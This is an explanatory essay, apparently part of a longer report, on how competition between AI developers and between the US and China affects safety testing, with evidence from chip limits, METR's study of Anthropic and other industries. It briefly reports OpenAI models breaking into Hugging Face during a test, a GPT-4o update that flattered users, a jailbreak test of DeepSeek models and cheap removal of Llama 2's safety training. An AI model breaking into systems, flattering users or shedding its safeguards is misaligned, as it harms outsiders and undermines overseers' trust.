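The United States and China agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI and create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical, except that China uses "AI" where the United States uses "SI".

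Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for such a channel to work, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. In the same article, Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, says that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. In the model of Emery and colleagues, a small gap also tempts competitors to cut safety, at least when a small lead matters a lot.

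Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in decisions about major military operations. He added that the agreement would not affect the two countries' competition for supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent.

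The military agreement is vague. China's account of the meeting says AI should remain under human control but mentions no specific limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* in the Czech outlet Volný. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. President Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

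At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi may be sincere, but a country that is behind also has an interest in slowing the country ahead of it. Trump told reporters after the trip that he and Xi would create some joint safety mechanisms, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*.

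None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI, though they could still reduce the danger. The planned dialogue includes an exchange of methods for testing models before release, and a warning about an escaped AI agent could prevent one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. But neither side can count the other's training runs as the naval powers could count battleships, because seeing a large data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are computing.

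### What chip limits did to Chinese developers

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, so many Chinese developers are short of chips even if they have plenty of money. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

Chinese developers quickly followed American ones despite the limits. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson argue that competitors learned from OpenAI's success which method to pursue, although the company revealed little about how it worked. They also think the chip shortage pushed Chinese developers to use computing power more efficiently.

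Later events are better evidence of delay. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had postponed R1's successor after failing to train it on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. In November 2025 the Chinese technology company Tencent said it would spend less on equipment that year than planned because it couldn't get enough AI chips. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving existing customers used up most of his team's computing power, while American developers could put far more into research. Chinese developers have a reason to blame the chip limits for disappointing results, but Tencent's lower spending supports their account.

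By November 2026, Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best that American law allowed them to buy. Bessent said this was because China was building its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. If he is right about the reason, China is accepting slower AI development now to become less dependent on a rival, which suggests that its government does not expect the next year or two to be decisive.

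The limits may also have encouraged Chinese developers to release open-weight models. A company with few chips can't serve millions of users itself, but if it publishes a model, other companies can run it on their own chips. China has also been courting other countries with open-source AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). But chip scarcity can't be the only reason for openness, because Meta released open-weight models when it could buy all the chips it could afford. Liang has said that openness also helps DeepSeek attract talented staff.

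There is less evidence that the chip shortage made releases hasty. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, tested models with a common technique for getting around safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Weak safeguards could result from a lack of computing power for testing, but also from different priorities or less experience. The American government is also not a neutral judge of Chinese products. A more direct concern is that if scarcity leads developers to publish their models, any faults they missed become harder to correct.

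### Is there a race between states?

Arbel and Tokson argue that the United States and China are not in a race because there is no finish line. The space race had one, the Moon landing, but each advance in AI is followed by another. A lead is also hard to keep, since competitors can read published research, hire away staff, copy models' outputs or steal files. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models to train their own. If one country's progress helps its rival this much, going faster gives it only a short lead and brings dangerous abilities to both countries sooner.

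Not all technology spreads so easily. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a few countries have kept their lead in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking machines for decades, because those depend on factories and skills that are hard to copy. AI depends on such machines too, and AI that improves itself could turn a short lead into a lasting one. They reply that returns are likely to diminish and that shortages of chips and electricity would slow the leader. But a government that gives this forecast only a 70% chance of being right might still want to be first.

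Leaders who believe they are in a race will act on that belief whether or not the prize is real. The missile gap did not exist, but American politicians still demanded more missiles. Arbel and Tokson accept this point and include it in their warning. When one state speeds up to protect itself, the other may see a threat and speed up too, and each then has evidence that it was right to worry. Showing that the prize is small would therefore help only if leaders on both sides believed it and could see that the other side did too.

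Neither government has acted as though it were in an all-out race. The United States says it must beat China, yet it has licensed the sale of advanced chips to China, and Chinese companies have bought few of them. American policy may be moving closer to the rhetoric. After his November trip, Trump suggested that exporting advanced chips had been "destructive" for the United States and had let other countries catch up. He also said he would ban American companies from building data centres abroad, though he had not yet discussed this with his advisers.

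## Where comparisons with other industries and periods fail

Most studies of economic pressure concern factories, airlines, oil companies and governments. Frontier AI developers differ from all of these, but a difference matters only if the finding depends on it. Aircraft run on kerosene and AI models on chips, for example, but this doesn't affect whether managers cut tests when a project is late. Several other differences do affect it, some making cuts more likely and others less likely.

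### Rich companies can still starve safety work

Factories short of cash have more worker injuries, and some firms close to failure gamble. Neither finding suggests that today's leading developers will rush much, because they have raised record sums. The findings apply better to a small developer with a few months' money left, or to a large one after a collapse in investment.

However, safety work also competes for chips. The nearest equivalent to a factory's safety budget is the share of computing power that a developer gives to safety, and outsiders don't know whether that share falls when a rival gets closer. In its autumn 2026 study of Anthropic, METR planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its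 Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The injury finding may hold for AI with chips in place of cash, but nobody has tested this.

### Customers can't escape the worst harms by leaving

Reactor owners and aircraft makers lose a lot of money after a serious accident, partly because their customers can go elsewhere. An airline can buy from Airbus, and a nervous passenger can choose another flight. But someone who stops using an AI developer's models because they distrust it can still be harmed by them. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, not while serving a customer who had accepted the risk.

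An airline passenger who pays extra for a safer flight gets the safety she paid for, but demand for safer AI is weaker when the dangers spread beyond the customers. Suppose a new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that would cost everyone on Earth $10,000 (the numbers are invented). The expected loss is $10 a person, or $80bn for eight billion people. But a single customer who moves to a safer developer hardly changes the chance of the disaster, so she has no selfish reason to pay even $1 more. AI developers are therefore more likely than aviation firms to rush when the dangers are of this kind.

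### No licence and no accident record

American airlines competed harder after 1978 without a rise in fatal accidents, and companies developed Covid-19 vaccines in under a year without skipping the large trials. In both cases a regulator could refuse permission, whereas an AI developer in the United States mostly decides for itself when a model is ready to release. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that information about AI's risks has come mainly from the companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves.

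An aviation inspector can demand records by law, whereas METR worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks by invitation. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published findings, and METR acknowledged that criticising the removals could affect its future access to companies. Competition can lead companies to cut back tests that no law protects, so this difference also makes rushing more likely.

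The lack of an accident record makes haste harder to recognise in AI development. If airlines complete ten million flights without a fatal accident, the risk is probably below 3 in ten million per flight. If developers release 20 frontier models without a catastrophe, the risk per release could still be as high as 14% by the same standard, because at that risk 20 safe releases in a row would happen about 5% of the time. Even this calculation overstates how much past releases show about the next one, since each new model is more capable than the ones before it.

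Developers have started to discuss a common measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training and is lower for stronger models. Each developer would promise not to pass a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's loss curve but warning that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, so a developer could respect the limit and still make its model more capable in that stage. Loss also doesn't measure how often a model does harm, so it can't replace an accident record.

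### What a developer can take back

In their model of early release, Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product. A developer that runs an AI model on its own computers can do so faster than almost any manufacturer. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users found that the new version flattered them absurdly. OpenAI began restoring the old version three days after the update. Fast withdrawal makes early release more tempting, because the developer can repair faults as customers find them. It also makes many mistakes less damaging, though it can't recover stolen data or undo the effects of bad advice that someone has already followed.

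Regulators could ground every 737 MAX, but no one can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks copies were circulating online. Later that year Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. Releasing weights too hastily therefore does more lasting damage than doing the same with an online service, so developers have more reason to delay releasing weights, as OpenAI did in 2025.

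Theft can turn the first kind of model into the second. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, says the training delay that Anthropic disclosed in its October prospectus lasted more than a month and was meant to better protect its weights. Anthropic also had a commercial reason for the delay, because a thief would get for free what the company had spent a great deal to make.

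### Haste before any release

Unlike a vaccine in a freezer, an AI model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, as the incidents of summer 2026 showed, and it can help to build its own successor. Much of the argument over OpenAI's and Google's rivalry rests on evidence about release dates, which doesn't show whether a developer was hasty in testing a model or using it internally before release.

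AI companies may use their most capable models internally for months before the public sees them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that unreleased models drove Anthropic's recent acceleration, and that the company finished training three of them between July and October 2026. Delaying a release doesn't necessarily reduce internal use. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Outsiders could see that Anthropic was holding the model back, but not what its staff were doing with it in the meantime.

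Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in capabilities research. Tech Trenches objects that the promise exempts safety and security work, and that Anthropic alone decides which work qualifies. Amodei also wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

How much progress a developer loses during such a wait depends on how useful the model is. If the model makes research 20% faster than the previous one did, the developer loses about three days of progress in a 14-day wait and 18 days in a 90-day wait. If it doubles the speed of research, the developer loses 90 days of progress in a 90-day wait. Developers could break the rule without customers or journalists noticing, and they would be most tempted to do so with the models that could change their research most, which are also the ones that most need checking.

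### Can a short lead compound?

Many pioneers in older industries lost their advantage, but AI might be an exception if better models speed up research.

Faster research doesn't automatically lengthen a developer's lead. Suppose two developers follow the same path, one two months behind the other, and each speeds up as its models improve. If the leader's pace doubles at some point on the path, the follower's pace doubles at the same point two months later. The lead is still two months, though it now represents twice as much progress. To lengthen it, the leader needs something the follower won't have on reaching the same point, such as more chips or a method that stays secret.

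The best public evidence on the speed of research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main benchmark measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests.

| Estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
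| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, with other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI has added about 0.8 times the old pace, but if the new pace is only 1.3 times the old one, AI has added about 0.24 times the old pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

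There are good reasons to doubt the central figure. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) points out. The real acceleration could also be greater if AI takes over more of the research. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. In a survey report that May, METR (2026) had explained that such estimates run high partly because people use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that would otherwise not have been worth doing.

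Readers can't settle the matter themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing what drives the acceleration could give others a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If he is right, rivals could copy the methods once they learned of them, so part of Anthropic's advantage depends on secrecy and might not last.

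The uncertainty matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. In a public report in August, the company said that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". In a private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

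On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, basing this judgment on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build rather than on what it had observed from current models (Zinner, 2026, in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Such a wide margin of error lets a company under competitive pressure decide whether it has crossed its own limit according to what suits it. No public evidence shows that Anthropic did this, and it made the disclosure nine days before its shares began trading, though securities law also gave it a reason to be frank.

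METR studied only one developer, so it couldn't establish whether Anthropic was advancing faster than the others. The lower estimate for all developers could mean that Anthropic really was accelerating more, but METR also considered that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

A company's lead can also grow through revenue, which pays for chips. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's sales were growing 3-fold to 4-fold a year while Anthropic's were growing about 10-fold from a smaller base, so OpenAI's early lead in sales had not kept a follower from catching up.

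The evidence that research at Anthropic has become faster is stronger than the evidence that leads grow by themselves. Executives may still hurry if they expect a lead to grow.

### Do safety and speed compete at all?

Under the testing rule, safety work counts as a delay, but some of it improves the product. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used people's ratings of answers to train GPT-3 to follow instructions, a method with roots in safety research. People preferred answers from a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A developer that skipped this work to save time would have had a worse product to sell.

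Amodei argues more broadly for a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's good safety practices because those practices attract talented staff. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to join Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi suspects that some recruits name a safety practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate the practice's value. Amodei concedes that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and that leading gives a company the most influence over the others but speeds up the whole field.

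Customers reward safety when they notice a fault and dislike it, which may help explain why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But customers sometimes like a fault. OpenAI said that the flattering version of GPT-4o had done well in trials with users, and that it released the model even though some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

Rare dangers are even harder for a market to punish. Suppose a fault causes a disaster once in a trillion requests. A customer that makes a million requests a year would encounter it about once in a million years, so it has no reason to ask about it. If all customers together make 100 billion requests a year, the disaster happens about once a decade. Finding such a fault beforehand takes time and chips but doesn't increase sales. Safety therefore conflicts with speed most over the shared catastrophes that people fear most from AI, and least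 over everyday reliability.

### Which findings carry over

| Past evidence | What carries over | What does not | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race experiments | People often answer a rival's risky move with their own | The size of the effect | Players risked small sums and could hurt nobody else |
| Injuries at firms short of cash | Scarcity can lead to safety cuts that nobody sees | The link to cash, at the richest developers | They have money, but safety work competes for chips |
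| Firms close to failure | Owners with little to lose may gamble | Restraint by lenders | Developers that sell shares may have no lender with a say |
| Profit forecasts and injuries | A deadline for results can squeeze safety spending | Any estimate for AI | Anthropic listed only in November 2026 |
| Reactors sold to private owners | Owners avoid accidents that would ruin them | Protection for everyone else | The worst AI harms would fall mostly on outsiders |
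| Boeing, Challenger and Deepwater Horizon | Dates and promises affect what people test and report | The assumption that danger begins with use by customers | A model can do harm inside the company |
| Airline deregulation | Firms can compete hard under enforced safety rules | The good safety record | American developers need no comparable licence |
| Covid-19 vaccines | Public money can buy speed without dropping tests | Independent approval before use | Developers mostly approve their own releases |
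| Studies of market pioneers | Followers can overtake a leader | Confidence that they usually will | AI can speed up the next round of research |
| Robodebt and MiDAS | Agencies count savings before a system works | Faults that a careful reader could predict | Language models fail in less predictable ways |
| Arms races and treaties | Fear of a rival speeds states up, and limits they can verify slow them down | Counting weapons from outside | A data centre's appearance doesn't reveal what its chips compute |
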